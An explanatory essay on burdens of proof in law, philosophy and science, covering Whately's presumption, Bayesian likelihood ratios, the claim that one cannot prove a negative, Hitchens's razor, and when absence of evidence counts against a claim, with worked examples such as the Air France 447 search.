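# The burden of proof and the evidence that extraordinary claims require

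## What is a burden of proof, and how does it relate to probability?

A burden of proof is a requirement to support a claim with reasons that meet some standard. The idea comes from the courts, where it determines which side must bring evidence and which side loses if the evidence falls short. The New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* quotes a Black's Law Dictionary entry that dates the phrase to the eighteenth century. Philosophers, scientists and people in everyday arguments have since applied the idea to questions that courts don't decide, such as whether there is a god or whether a technology that doesn't exist yet will be developed.

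Suppose two friends disagree about strange lights in the sky. One thinks a few of them are alien spacecraft, and challenges the other to explain them some other way. The other replies that anyone who believes in alien spacecraft should produce one. Their disagreement is partly about the facts, but it could continue even if they agreed on all the evidence: thousands of people have reported lights, most of the reports have dull explanations, a handful have none, and nobody has a piece of a ship. This is because each friend has a different rule for what to think when the evidence doesn't settle the question. The believer counts an unexplained light as an alien visit until someone explains it, while the sceptic counts it as nothing in particular until someone shows otherwise. More facts about the lights might end the disagreement, but they would not show which rule was right. Pigliucci and Boudry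 (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, complain that both camps in such disputes tend to throw the burden of proof at each other as a rhetorical move.

### The burden in court

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two requirements. Solum (1994), in *You Prove It! Why Should I?*, separates the burden of production, which requires a party to raise an issue, from the burden of persuasion, which requires the party to then satisfy a standard of proof on that issue. The judge decides whether a party has met the burden of production, and a plaintiff who has not met it does not get to the jury. Under the New York Courts' definition, a party meets this burden by offering enough evidence for a jury to rationally find in its favour, when the evidence is read as favourably to that party as is reasonable.

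The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the case fails to convince, which Solum calls the risk of nonpersuasion, and how convincing the case has to be. Suppose a plaintiff claims that a defendant's carelessness caused an injury, and must show that this is more likely than not. If the jurors are certain either way, the burden makes no difference. If the evidence gives them no information about the cause, the defendant wins. If they are somewhere in between, the plaintiff wins only if they find the claim more likely than not, so the defendant wins at exactly 50/50.

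The burden matters only when people don't know the answer. In *Burden of Proof and Cause of Action*, Wexler and Effron (1984) say that it has very little to do with proof. They compare it to a traffic light that shows red and green at once. A sensible driver stops and goes on only after checking that the way is clear, so the green light has the burden of proof and the red light has the benefit of the doubt. They also compare a burden to tossing a coin that someone has weighted in advance. The two legal burdens can fall on different parties. In Wexler and Effron's example, the accused must plead provocation, but the prosecution must then disprove it.

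How strong the proof must be depends on the kind of case. American law has three usual standards, which the U.S. Supreme Court ranked in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). The lowest is the preponderance of the evidence, which lawyers elsewhere call the balance of probabilities. It applies to ordinary suits over money, where society has little stake in who wins and lets the two parties share the risk of a mistake about equally. The highest is proof beyond reasonable doubt, which applies to criminal convictions and puts nearly all of that risk on society. Clear and convincing evidence falls between them, and courts use it for some accusations of fraud, for deportation and for stripping people of citizenship.

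Frank Addington's mother petitioned to have him committed indefinitely to a mental hospital. The Texas Supreme Court thought a preponderance of the evidence was enough, while Addington wanted the criminal standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court chose the middle standard, clear and convincing evidence. The justices reasoned that someone who could lose his liberty should not have to bear half the risk of error, but that psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to meet the criminal standard, even for people who badly needed treatment. They also acknowledged that no one had directly studied how jurors understand the three standards.

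Which side carries the burden of proof is a separate question from how strong its evidence must be. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a food distributor had to show that its sales staff were exempt from overtime pay, and the lower courts had required clear and convincing evidence. The justices left the burden on the employer but lowered the standard to a preponderance of the evidence. This lower standard is the default in American civil cases, unless a statute or the Constitution requires a higher one or the government is taking unusually coercive action against an individual.

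Burdens of proof also arise outside the courtroom. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) includes an everyday example from John Henry Wigmore, the American authority on the law of evidence. A wants M to invest in a property, B wants M not to, and M will invest only after learning that it will be profitable. If M remains in doubt, B gets what he wants without saying anything. A bears the risk of nonpersuasion because M's default is not to invest.

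Wexler and Effron doubt that the notion applies to science. A scientist, they write, never has to reach a conclusion unless the evidence is conclusive, and so doesn't need a rule for other cases. But scientists constantly decide which results to build on and which to ignore when they are far from certain. Pigliucci and Boudry give climate change as an example of a burden that shifted within science. Early on it was fair to ask for compelling evidence that human activity was warming the planet, and once that evidence had accumulated, the burden passed to the doubters. Still, Wexler and Effron have a point. The two friends arguing about lights are not in M's position, because nobody is waiting for their verdict and they can both say that they don't know, which a court may not do. Anyone who applies the legal idea to arguments like theirs has to say what the default is.

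### Whately's occupied ground

Richard Whately, an English logician and archbishop of Dublin, gave an influential account of the burden of proof in *Elements of Rhetoric* (fifth edition, 1836). He described a presumption in favour of a view as a "pre-occupation of the ground", not a preponderance of probability. The view stands until someone brings a sufficient reason against it, and the burden of proof lies on whoever wants to overturn it.

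Whately's first illustration is the presumption of innocence. It means only that the accusers must prove their charge, and that the prisoner goes free if he can rebut it. It doesn't mean that everyone believes he is innocent, since the court would then release him at once, or that most people on trial are innocent. Similarly, a man in possession of land need not prove his title until someone else establishes a claim to it, whether or not he is likely to be the rightful owner.

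Whately thought speakers constantly gave up this advantage. He compared them to troops who could easily hold a fortress but march out to fight in the open, where they may lose. A man who faces a baseless accusation does best to deny it and challenge the accuser to prove it. If he instead collects every scrap of evidence for his own innocence, the evidence may look thin and raise a suspicion that nobody had before.

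The difficulty is in deciding which side has the presumption. Whately gives it to every existing institution, reasoning that change is not a good in itself, and to prevailing opinion against anything that contradicts it. On this account, Christianity had the burden of proof in the first century, when a Jewish peasant claimed to be the promised deliverer. By Whately's day it had the presumption, and those who denied its divine origin owed some conceivable account of how else it arose. This rule favours different religions in different countries. Whately more or less accepts this, and in a dispute between an Anglican and a Presbyterian he gives each a presumption in favour of his own church. That is reasonable enough as advice about whether to change churches, but it doesn't help determine which church is right.

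Presumptions can also conflict. Someone who proposes to abolish a restriction faces the presumption against change. Whately says they may answer that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders must show that it is necessary. The burden then shifts to the defenders, though two competent debaters could keep shifting it to each other for some time.

### Having reasons and giving them

Anyone who denies that dinosaurs are extinct surely has to argue for the denial, while someone who mentions the established view doesn't have to defend it. This is puzzling, because people who want only to get at the truth should believe a claim, or its denial, as firmly as the evidence warrants. It is hard to see how one side could fairly need less evidence than the other.

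Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2013), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, hold that both observations are correct because they concern different burdens. The burden of having reasons, which they call "attitudinal", is the requirement to possess enough evidence for what one believes or does. The burden of giving reasons, which they call "dialectical", is the requirement to produce evidence at a given point in a discussion. They compare the difference to visa rules. A foreigner who needs a visa to be in the United States must have one for the whole stay. He doesn't have to carry it on a walk across a frozen lake, but he may have to show it at Newark airport.

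The burden of having grounds for a belief and the burden of arguing for a claim can each exist without the other. A man who believes he is in pain needs grounds for that belief even if the subject never comes up. A man who knows he is not in pain may have to argue that he is in pain, for example to show a third party how gullible his listener is.

Only the burden of giving reasons can be discharged or shifted to an opponent. The requirement to have evidence for a belief remains even when it is met, just as a traveller with a valid visa still needs a visa. If the evidence collapsed, the believer ought to give up the belief. Nor can the believer hand this requirement to an opponent, since it concerns whether this person may reasonably hold this belief, and the opponent's lack of evidence would not supply any. Giving reasons, by contrast, is a task that arises at some stage of a conversation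 and can be completed. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster imagine a drill sergeant who insists that a recruit is not in pain. The recruit points out that a girder fell on him. This discharges the recruit's burden, or at least lightens it, and if the sergeant persists, it is his turn to give reasons.

The two burdens also become heavier for different reasons. The burden of having reasons gets heavier only when the standard rises. For example, a manufacturer may believe that its product is reliable because it meets the industry's benchmark, but need better evidence for that belief once a rival has met a stricter benchmark. The burden of giving reasons also depends on how pressing the demand is and how hard it is to meet. Two prosecutors may both have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but the one with a smoking gun has an easier job than the one who alleges a poison that takes twenty years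 to act.

A burden of having reasons could still be movable if it were redefined so that people carry it only while their evidence falls short. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster doubt that most writers mean this, because those writers allow that a person may lack evidence and still owe nobody an argument. For example, a normally reliable colleague might say that it's raining after barely glancing at the window. She may not have good enough grounds, but arguably it is still up to the person who disputes her report to say why.

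Whately's presumption makes most sense as a rule about giving reasons. Someone whose belief has the presumption in its favour may not have to argue for it, but still needs reasons to hold it. Whately warned that people who grow up in a Christian country often never ask why they should believe Christianity until somebody attacks it, and then look for answers to the objections when they should look for reasons in its favour. Converts in Polynesia, for whom the religion was new, asked for the reasons first, and he thought that those who accepted it believed on better grounds than many of his own countrymen.

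### What probability adds

Probability gives a way to work out how much evidence is enough, using two quantities. The prior probability of a claim is its probability before considering the evidence under discussion. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 favours the claim and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 is worthless, however striking it sounds, because it is equally probable whether the claim is true or false.

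Bayes' rule combines the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the posterior odds are the odds once the evidence is in. With H for the claim and E for the evidence, this is

P(H given E) / P(not-H given E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)]

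The proof starts with the probability that H and E are both true, which equals both P(E) × P(H given E) and P(H) × P(E given H). These two products are therefore equal, and the same holds with not-H in place of H. Dividing the equation for H by the equation for not-H cancels P(E).

A medical test illustrates the rule. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 has a disease. The test has a sensitivity of 99%, meaning that it comes out positive for 99 of every 100 people who have the disease. It also comes out positive for 5% of the people who don't. If someone chosen at random tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease?

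The prior odds are 1 to 999, and the likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.05, or 19.8. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of 19.8 to 999. The probability that this person has the disease is therefore 19.8 / (19.8 + 999), or about 1.9%.

Among 100,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 99 of those test positive. Of the 99,900 healthy people, 5%, or 4,995, also test positive. So only 99 of the 5,094 positive results are correct, which is about 2%, though many people expect a figure nearer 95%. The test is a good one, and a positive result raises the probability of disease almost twentyfold, but that probability was only 0.1% before the test.

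The same positive result means something different when the prior odds change. If the patient has symptoms, and 1 in 10 people with those symptoms have the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the posterior odds are 2.2 to 1, or about 69%. That would satisfy a civil court that asked only whether illness was more likely than not. For the person chosen at random, meeting that standard would take evidence with a likelihood ratio above 999. A second positive test would raise that person's probability of illness from 2% to about 28%, and a third to about 89%, provided that the errors are independent. If something in the person's blood causes a false positive every time, repeating the test adds nothing. Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence draws on the same arithmetic.

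The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* credits Finkelstein and Fairley (1970) with one of the first systematic accounts of how Bayes' theorem could help evaluate evidence at trial. Likelihood ratios are now a common measure of how relevant a piece of evidence is.

Pigliucci and Boudry want to use the rule to assign burdens of proof outside the courts. They argue that when the costs of error don't matter, the burden belongs to whoever defends the claim with the low prior. Given what physicists and engineers know about interstellar travel, frequent alien visits are very improbable, so the friend who believes in them must provide substantial evidence. A televised landing at the United Nations would be enough. This supplies the default missing from the quarrel about the lights, and unlike Whately's, it depends on how likely the claim is to be true.

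It also moves the dispute to the prior. The believer may say that all those reports have already made alien visits quite probable, and Bayes' rule alone won't correct him, because it works with whatever prior he chooses. Starting everyone at 50/50 doesn't settle it, because the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. Solum's example is a dish of ice cream that nobody knows anything about. If it is either too cold or just right, equal shares give "too cold" a probability of one half. Adding the possibility that it is almost too cold lowers that to a third, though nobody has learned anything about the ice cream. Pigliucci and Boudry propose taking priors from the agreement of the relevant experts. Ufologists will say that they are the relevant experts, and the reply is that they have yet to persuade other scientists of this. That seems right about ufology, but it helps less where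 the recognised experts are divided.

Some burdens of proof don't follow the probabilities. Whately made this point about criminal trials. If most people who come to trial are guilty, a rule that followed the prior would make the accused prove his innocence. Solum gives two cases that show the difference between inferring what probably happened and assigning a burden. In the first, a mother has told her friends that she is leaving everything to one of her two sons, and after her death a servant sees Tom read the will and burn it. Without a will the brothers split the estate, so Tom had a motive to burn it only if it favoured Bill. A court can infer that it probably did, which is ordinary reasoning about probability. In the second, a company shreds its files under a routine two-year policy, a few days before a rival sues it. Those files were the only papers that could have settled the claim,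 and nobody can say what was in them. The court may still presume the worst of files that a company destroys unreasonably, and so require the company to prove that it broke no law. A Bayesian could come up with a prior for the contents of the files, but the court doesn't need one to decide who must prove what.

*Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) describes a court as unable to search for evidence itself, so it has to divide that work between the parties. If no evidence arrives, the party with the burden of proof loses. The two friends can each use Bayes' rule to work out how strongly to believe in alien visitors given the evidence they share, but the rule doesn't determine which of them has to speak first. If neither speaks, the odds stay the same, but under a burden of proof the friend who bears it loses.

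## Does the burden fall on whoever says that something exists?

The friend who doubts that the lights are alien spacecraft says that nobody can prove a negative, so nobody can fairly ask him to prove that there are no alien visitors. He concludes that the friend who believes in them must prove that they exist. The rule is old. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (Dare and Kingsbury, 2008) quotes a dialogue by the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley in which one character insists that proof "should lie on him who has the affirmative".

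Written out in full, the argument needs three premises:

1. Nobody can prove a negative, such as the claim that something doesn't exist.
2. Nobody can owe what is impossible to provide.
3. One side or the other must owe a proof.

It follows that the burden of proof falls on whoever says the thing exists. People usually leave out the third premise, but the argument needs it, because the first two only excuse the person who denies the thing exists from having to prove that denial. They are consistent with neither side having to prove anything.

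In court, a judge makes the third premise true. Cargile notes in *On the Burden of Proof* that the judge could assign the job of proving a claim to either party. The two friends have no judge, so the popular argument is supposed to replace the ruling with a deduction, which depends heavily on its premises.

Both believers and atheists accept that you can't prove a negative. *You can't prove a negative* (2013), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, describes believers who use the idea to mean that no argument could ever show them that God doesn't exist. The post also quotes the atheist writer Susan Jacoby, who grants that an atheist can't prove there is no God, for the same reason. In *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe* (2011), the journalist Tom Standage complains of people who want proof that a technology does no harm, which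 he thinks is as impossible as proving that there are no black swans. But if the popular argument works, a manufacturer who says that a new drug has no dangerous side effects is making a negative claim and doesn't have to give any evidence, which few people who like the argument about spacecraft would accept.

### Proving a negative

In *You Can Prove a Negative*, the philosopher Steven Hales says he thinks the first premise, that nobody can prove a negative, is false. He points out that logicians can prove the law of non-contradiction, which is the negative claim that nothing is both true and false. The premise is itself a negative, so if it were true, nobody could prove it. And anyone who can prove a claim can also prove that the claim is not false, which is a negative too.

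This is all correct, but many people who use the slogan mean claims that something doesn't exist. Some of those can be proved too, such as the claim that there is no largest prime. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is exactly divisible only by 1 and itself. If there were a largest prime, we could multiply together all the primes up to and including it, and add 1. Dividing the result by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it exactly. But every whole number above 1 has at least one prime factor, so the result must have a prime factor larger than the supposed largest prime, which is a contradiction. For example, if 13 were the largest prime, the result would be 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031, which is 59 × 509, and both of those are primes above 13.

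Some negatives can be proved easily outside mathematics too. Pigliucci and Boudry give the example that they are not carrying a million dollars in their pockets. They add that they have no obligation to turn out their pockets whenever somebody suggests otherwise, which is a second problem for the popular argument. If people were excused from proving a negative only because they couldn't, Pigliucci and Boudry would have to prove this one.

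A defender of the slogan may answer that no search gives certainty, since Bigfoot might always be hiding in the next stand of trees. Hales quotes Richard Dawkins conceding that we can never "absolutely prove the non-existence of anything", but replies that positive conclusions from experience are uncertain too. Our only grounds for expecting water from the kitchen tap are that it has always come out before. In Prospect's *Grayling's question*, the philosopher A. C. Grayling separates two senses of proof. Demonstrative proof is watertight and exists only in mathematics and logic. Everywhere else, proving something means giving enough evidence that it would be irrational to reject the conclusion. People prove negatives all the time in this second sense, whereas nobody could demonstratively prove even that Bigfoot exists, because a body on the table might be a very good fake. The first premise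 looks true only to someone who applies the strict standard to denials and the relaxed one to everything else.

Some arguments in American courts also confuse the philosophical and arithmetical meanings of "negative". *The Negative Effect Fallacy* (2017) distinguishes the two, and describes appellate arguments and opinions that start from the premise that "it is never easy to prove a negative". In arithmetic, a negative effect is a decrease, so someone who thinks a law reduced burglaries can test this with the same statistics as someone who thinks it increased them.

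### How big is the search?

Grammar can't determine who has the burden either, because people can restate any existence claim as a denial. Let A stand for "is a unicorn". Then, as Pigliucci and Boudry note,

"something is A" means the same as "it is not the case that everything is not-A",

"nothing is A" means the same as "everything is not-A".

Someone who says that there are no unicorns can rephrase this as a positive claim, that everything in the world is something other than a unicorn, which the believer then denies. Pigliucci and Boudry rightly call such moves word play, but if the burden of proof always fell on whoever makes the positive claim, it would depend on this kind of rephrasing.

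One real difference remains after the rewording. A single unicorn would prove that unicorns exist, but proving that they don't requires a complete search, unless some general argument rules them out. How much harder the denial is to prove depends on the place and on how many of the things there are to find. Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 closed boxes, and a ring is in one of them. Someone who opens boxes in random order will find it after about 500 on average, whereas proving that there is no ring in the warehouse means opening all 1,000, which is only about twice the work. If there were nine rings in different boxes, the average search for the first would end after about 100, and the denial would take ten times the work. A complete search of a pocket takes a few seconds, but Pigliucci and Boudry say that proving alien spacecraft never visit would require monitoring the entire surface of the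 planet without a break, which nobody can do.

A general argument can remove the need for a search, even in an infinite domain, just as mathematicians can prove a claim about all primes without checking each one. Hales similarly argues that unicorns never existed because, if they had, there would be unicorn fossils, and there are none. One can dispute the premises, but he warns against demanding a proof of every premise, since each proof would have its own premises and nobody would ever finish proving anything.

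Existence claims can also be impossible to prove. Someone who says that there is a lake of wine on a planet in a distant galaxy can't produce a sample, and the person who denies it can't search the galaxy. By the second premise, neither of them owes a proof, which makes the third premise false. Other claims don't fit the scheme. To prove that every poison has an antidote, a chemist would have to go through all the poisons. To refute it, the chemist would have to show that no antidote exists for one of them.

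### Owing the impossible

The second premise has some support in law. Lawyers call a demand for impossible proof *probatio diabolica*, or the devil's proof, and courts try to relieve whoever faces one. For example, the owner of a patented manufacturing process may suspect a rival of using it but be unable to see inside the rival's factory. One remedy is to presume that the rival used the process unless it shows that it used another. The owner makes the positive claim here, but the impossibility of proving it counts in the owner's favour because the burden depends on who can get at the evidence.

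The premise is also much more plausible as a claim about giving reasons than as a claim about having them. It would be unfair to require someone to produce evidence that nobody could obtain, but a person who can't get evidence for a belief can always decline to hold it. If it were impossible to find any reason to think that there are no alien visitors, the doubting friend would have to say that he didn't know whether there were any, rather than deny it.

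Pigliucci and Boudry give an example where the burden clearly falls on the person who denies a claim. Historians who say that the Nazis used Zyklon B, a cyanide pesticide, to murder people in gas chambers are making a positive claim, but they no longer have to establish it because historians did that work long ago. The burden is now on anyone who denies it. Pigliucci and Boudry suggest that the popular rule comes from a narrower one, that where experts have no view, whoever makes the new or interesting claim should argue for it. Believers in auras or psychic forces do make positive claims, so the popular rule usually puts the burden on the correct side in those disputes, though for the wrong reason.

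### Should either side have a heavier burden?

Dare and Kingsbury hold that uneven burdens of proof make sense mainly where people want something other than the truth, so they would not look for a better rule. Under the guidelines of the Auckland Debating Association, an adjudicator can't penalise a team's factual error unless the other team points it out. This is sensible for a contest in debating skill, but would be bizarre if anyone were trying to find out whether the motion was true. Courts also have aims besides truth. Police in New Zealand found marijuana in Chris Fowlie's pocket, but the judge ruled that the search was unreasonable, excluded the evidence and dismissed the charge. Safety can also justify an uneven burden. A man who lends a handyman a ladder should show that it is safe, because a fall is much worse than an uncleaned gutter.

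Dare and Kingsbury argue that a default is a handicap when people want only the truth, because it holds one view to a lower standard than its rivals. Their example is the stomach ulcer. In the early 1980s doctors believed that excess acid caused ulcers. In 1983 two Australian researchers, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, began reporting a link with a bacterium. The Australian Gastroenterology Society refused Marshall's report for its annual meeting, though it turned away only 8 of 67 submissions. In 1988 a double-blind trial of antibiotics against the standard treatment clearly showed the bacterium's role, but the US National Institutes of Health didn't endorse antibiotics as the default until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury concede that caution may have justified some of the delay, since the old treatment healed about 95% of patients and was very safe, while the antibiotics had side effects.

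Dare and Kingsbury argue that proponents of a new theory bear the same burden of proof as supporters of the established one, but have more work to do because those supporters have already done theirs. Bayes' rule shows how this can be so. Suppose that scientists may assert any theory once the odds on it reach 19 to 1, or 95%. If the established theory is already at 19 to 1, its supporters need no more evidence. A rival at 1 to 19 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 361 to reach the same threshold, since 361 × 1/19 = 19.

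Dare and Kingsbury allow exceptions when an uneven burden helps people find the truth. Taxpayers have to prove their income because they keep the records. Buyers of used cars have to look for faults, even though the seller knows the car better, because the seller has a motive to keep quiet. It doesn't matter in either case who asserts that something exists.

In *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster agree that in a pure search for truth both sides need equally good reasons for what they believe. The probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1, so evidence that raises one lowers the other by the same amount, and neither side can be held to a stricter standard. But they argue that the burden of giving reasons can still be uneven, because people have limited time and making everyone argue for everything would waste it. For example, a guest at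 a party shouldn't have to prove that his name is Chris, but someone who claims that the Crimean War was a fake should say why before anyone else checks.

In one story, a man came up to the pianist Edward Steuermann after a concert and said he had written an essay proving that nobody can play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann said that he did. The man thought for a while and told him he was lying. Steuermann is a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to refute the essay. Whether he has to do anything more depends on the purpose of the conversation. Onlookers who want to know whether it can be done may take his word, since he is an authority on his own playing. If he and the essayist are trying to reach agreement, he owes some evidence, which he could provide in a few minutes if there were a piano nearby.

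It is sometimes more efficient for the person who doubts a claim to argue first. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster note that people are quick to believe sensational stories, so when an outrageous rumour is spreading, it may be best for someone to rebut it at once, even though whoever started it should have had to defend it.

### Is possibility the default?

The dispute about free will is a test case. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Compatibilists think people could have free will even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this. Lycan, in *Free Will and the Burden of Proof* (2003), holds that compatibilism is the default "on any topic". On his view, anyone who says that something is impossible must argue for it, unless the impossibility is obvious. Hyperpapeterie's *Prima-facie incompatibilities* (2006), a blog report of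 one of Lycan's classes, gives the reason. Two claims are incompatible only if a deductive argument leads from one to the denial of the other, so anyone who alleges incompatibility has to establish a necessary truth.

Lycan's default reverses the popular rule that the burden falls on whoever says that something exists. To call something possible is to say that there is at least one way things could have gone in which it happens. That is an existence claim, but Lycan puts the burden on those who deny it.

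Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster find two readings of the default. On the first, which they call very controversial, people may believe without any evidence that something is possible. For example, the digit of pi in decimal place 10 to the power 100 is far beyond any that anyone has computed, and it isn't obviously impossible for it to be odd, or for it to be even. But the digits of pi could not have been different, so one of the two is impossible, and someone who believed in both possibilities by default would certainly have a false belief. On the second reading, compatibilists need not add to their case until their opponents come up with something new. This is easier to accept, but it settles less, because incompatibilists have been offering arguments for a long time.

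Philosophers still disagree about who bears the burden of proof in the debate over free will. Kadri Vihvelin argues that both sides must show that free will is possible, and that incompatibilists must also show that no deterministic world contains it. On her view, compatibilists therefore need only show that the arguments against them fail. *Whose argumentative burden, which incompatibilist arguments?* rejects this division of the burden. *Concerns about Lycan's commonsensism* (2022) endorses Lycan's reliance on common sense but still calls it plausible that compatibilists have the burden.

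### Plausibility and shifting burdens

Pigliucci and Boudry build on Robert Brown's 1970 proposal. On this view, telling opponents that they have the burden means claiming that one's own position is more plausible at the outset. This applies equally well to the Zyklon B and spacecraft examples, and it doesn't matter who is affirming and who is denying. In answer to a reader who couldn't see how having the burden differs from probably being wrong, Heck (2017) likewise thinks that such talk is usually about which position is more plausible beforehand.

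If "burden of proof" meant only that a view starts out less plausible, the phrase would be redundant. A burden also determines who should argue next, and not every difference in plausibility does that. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster doubt that a slight edge for one view should change how anyone looks for evidence. It would be strange if people whose view was 55% likely didn't have to argue for it, while those whose rival view was 45% likely did. Brown's proposal is also hard to apply where the starting plausibility is in dispute, as with free will. In *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) concludes that rules based on the form of a claim, on degree of belief or on consequences all fail to help philosophers.

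The burden can also move during an argument. Pigliucci and Boudry take a distinction between global and local burdens from Henry Prakken, who studies legal argument. A global burden stays fixed throughout a discussion because it concerns what each side ultimately wants to establish, while local burdens arise over particular steps. A prosecutor has to prove guilt throughout a trial, but if the defence says that a witness is lying for money, the defence has to support that accusation.

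In the climate debate, some people who reject the consensus say that scientists produced it to protect their funding. Pigliucci and Boudry hold that those who make this local claim must supply the evidence for it. They also hold that the overall burden has passed to the doubters, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that global burdens are fixed. The natural solution is to treat the burden as fixed within one discussion and let a later discussion start from what the earlier one established. Someone who doubts human-caused warming now is then making the same denial as someone who doubted it decades ago, but in a different discussion.

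### Hitchens's razor

In *God Is Not Great* (2007), the journalist Christopher Hitchens wrote that "What can be asserted without evidence can also be dismissed without evidence." This principle, now called Hitchens's razor, resembles an older Latin saying, *quod gratis asseritur, gratis negatur* ("what is freely asserted is freely denied"). However, dismissing a claim means declining to believe it or to spend time on it, whereas denying it means asserting that it is false.

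Suppose a coin is under a cup and neither of two people has seen it. One says it is heads. She has no evidence, and she was equally likely to say so whichever way the coin landed, so the likelihood ratio of her statement is 1 and the odds stay even. The other person may dismiss her claim. If he replies that it is tails, he has no evidence either, and she may dismiss his claim. Heck (2013) objects to philosophers who argue that their own view is reasonable to believe because their opponents have the burden of proof and haven't met it.

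The razor also needs a limit on what counts as asserting something without evidence. A stranger who says that his name is Chris offers nothing else in support, but it would be wrong to dismiss him, because people are usually right about their own names and so his saying it is evidence. The razor works best on claims that were improbable to begin with, and then their low probability is most of the reason to dismiss them. The friend who denies that the lights are alien spacecraft is better placed than the man guessing tails, but only because he has reasons for his denial. He knows something about how far away the stars are and how hard it would be to cross the distance.

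## When does finding nothing count against a claim?

The doubting friend can add that after decades of reported sightings nobody has produced a piece of an alien ship. The believer replies with a popular slogan, "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." Taken literally, the slogan is false whenever the missing evidence would have supported the claim. In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (2011), Stephens quotes Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, using it in 2002 about weapons of mass destruction that nobody had found in Iraq, and notes that Carl Sagan used it about intelligent life on other planets.

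### What silence does to the odds

Let H be the claim and E an observation that would support it. H can be true along with E or along with not-E, so

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not-E) × P(H given not-E).

P(H) is an average of the two probabilities that H could have after someone looks for E, weighted by P(E) and P(not-E). If one of them is above the average, the other must be below it, provided that neither outcome was certain in advance. So if seeing E would raise the probability of H, failing to see E must lower it.

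Suppose someone in a snowbound cabin thinks there is a 30% chance that a bear came by in the night. They think there is a 25% chance of finding tracks in the snow, and finding tracks would make them 90% confident that a bear came. Finding no tracks must then lower their confidence to 10%, because 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. In *Objective Evidence and Absence* (2008), Strevens calls an equivalent result the "risk principle", which states that a test can support a claim only if it could also have counted against it.

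How far the probability falls depends on two numbers. Let p be the chance of seeing E if H is true, and q the chance of seeing it if H is false. The chances of not seeing it are then 1 − p and 1 − q, so the likelihood ratio of silence is

(1 − p) / (1 − q).

Let p be the probability that a search finds evidence if the claim is true, and q the probability that it does if the claim is false. Finding nothing multiplies the odds of the claim by (1 − p) / (1 − q). If p = 0.9 and q = 0.01, this ratio is 0.1 / 0.99, or about 0.1, so someone who started at 50% drops to about 9%. If p = 0.02 and q = 0.01, the ratio is 0.98 / 0.99, or about 0.99, and the same person drops only to 49.7%.

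Since 1 − q can't be more than 1, the ratio is never below 1 − p. So the absence of a sign can barely count against a claim, even if its presence would be overwhelming evidence for it. A televised landing at the United Nations would settle the argument about alien visitors, but if real visitors had only one chance in a thousand of making one, its absence lowers the odds on them by at most 0.1 percent. If the claim makes the evidence certain, then p = 1, the ratio is 0, and finding nothing refutes the claim.

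Stephens lists three conditions for reasoning this way. People must start out uncertain about the claim. The evidence must be more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. They must also take account of their background knowledge, which can make the evidence equally probable either way. If a friend who always covers up bear tracks is staying in the cabin, clear snow is just as likely after a bear's visit as after a quiet night, so the others can't infer anything from it. If the friend covered only half of the tracks, visible tracks would be less likely after a visit but still more likely than after a quiet night, so clear snow would still be some evidence against a visit.

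The person also has to look. Someone who never opens the cabin door will see no tracks whether or not there was a bear. Similarly, a drug company that has never looked for side effects can't cite having found none as even slight evidence that the drug is safe. Stephens thinks the Iraq case passes this test because the inspectors did search, so their failure to find weapons was some evidence that there were no weapons. That seems right, but how strong that evidence was depends on how likely they were to find weapons that somebody was trying to hide. It also doesn't follow that anyone should have concluded there were no weapons, since other evidence could have outweighed the failed search.

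### When searches fail together

Several weak searches that find nothing can together count heavily against a claim. Suppose a search has a 30% chance of finding a thing that is there, and never raises a false alarm. One failed search multiplies the odds that the thing is there by 0.7. Ten independent failures multiply them by 0.7^10, or about 0.028, so a starting probability of 50% falls below 3%.

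Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the thing is somewhere none of the searches can reach, and that otherwise each search has a 60% chance of finding it. Each search on its own still has a 30% chance of success, but the chance that all ten fail is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4¹⁰, or just over one half. The ten failures therefore only halve the odds that the thing exists, and a thousand more would hardly lower them further.

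The search for Air France Flight 447 had a blind spot like this. The plane disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard, and two ships listened for 31 days for the acoustic beacons on its flight recorders but heard nothing. French investigators later asked a group of analysts to work out where the wreck probably lay, given all the failed searches. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) explains that the analysts gave each beacon an 80% chance of surviving the crash, and the sensors a 90% chance of picking up a working beacon within range. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 92% chance of hearing at least one. If they survived or failed together, the chance was 72%. The analysts settled on 77%, so they multiplied the weight of every location the ships had covered by 0.23.

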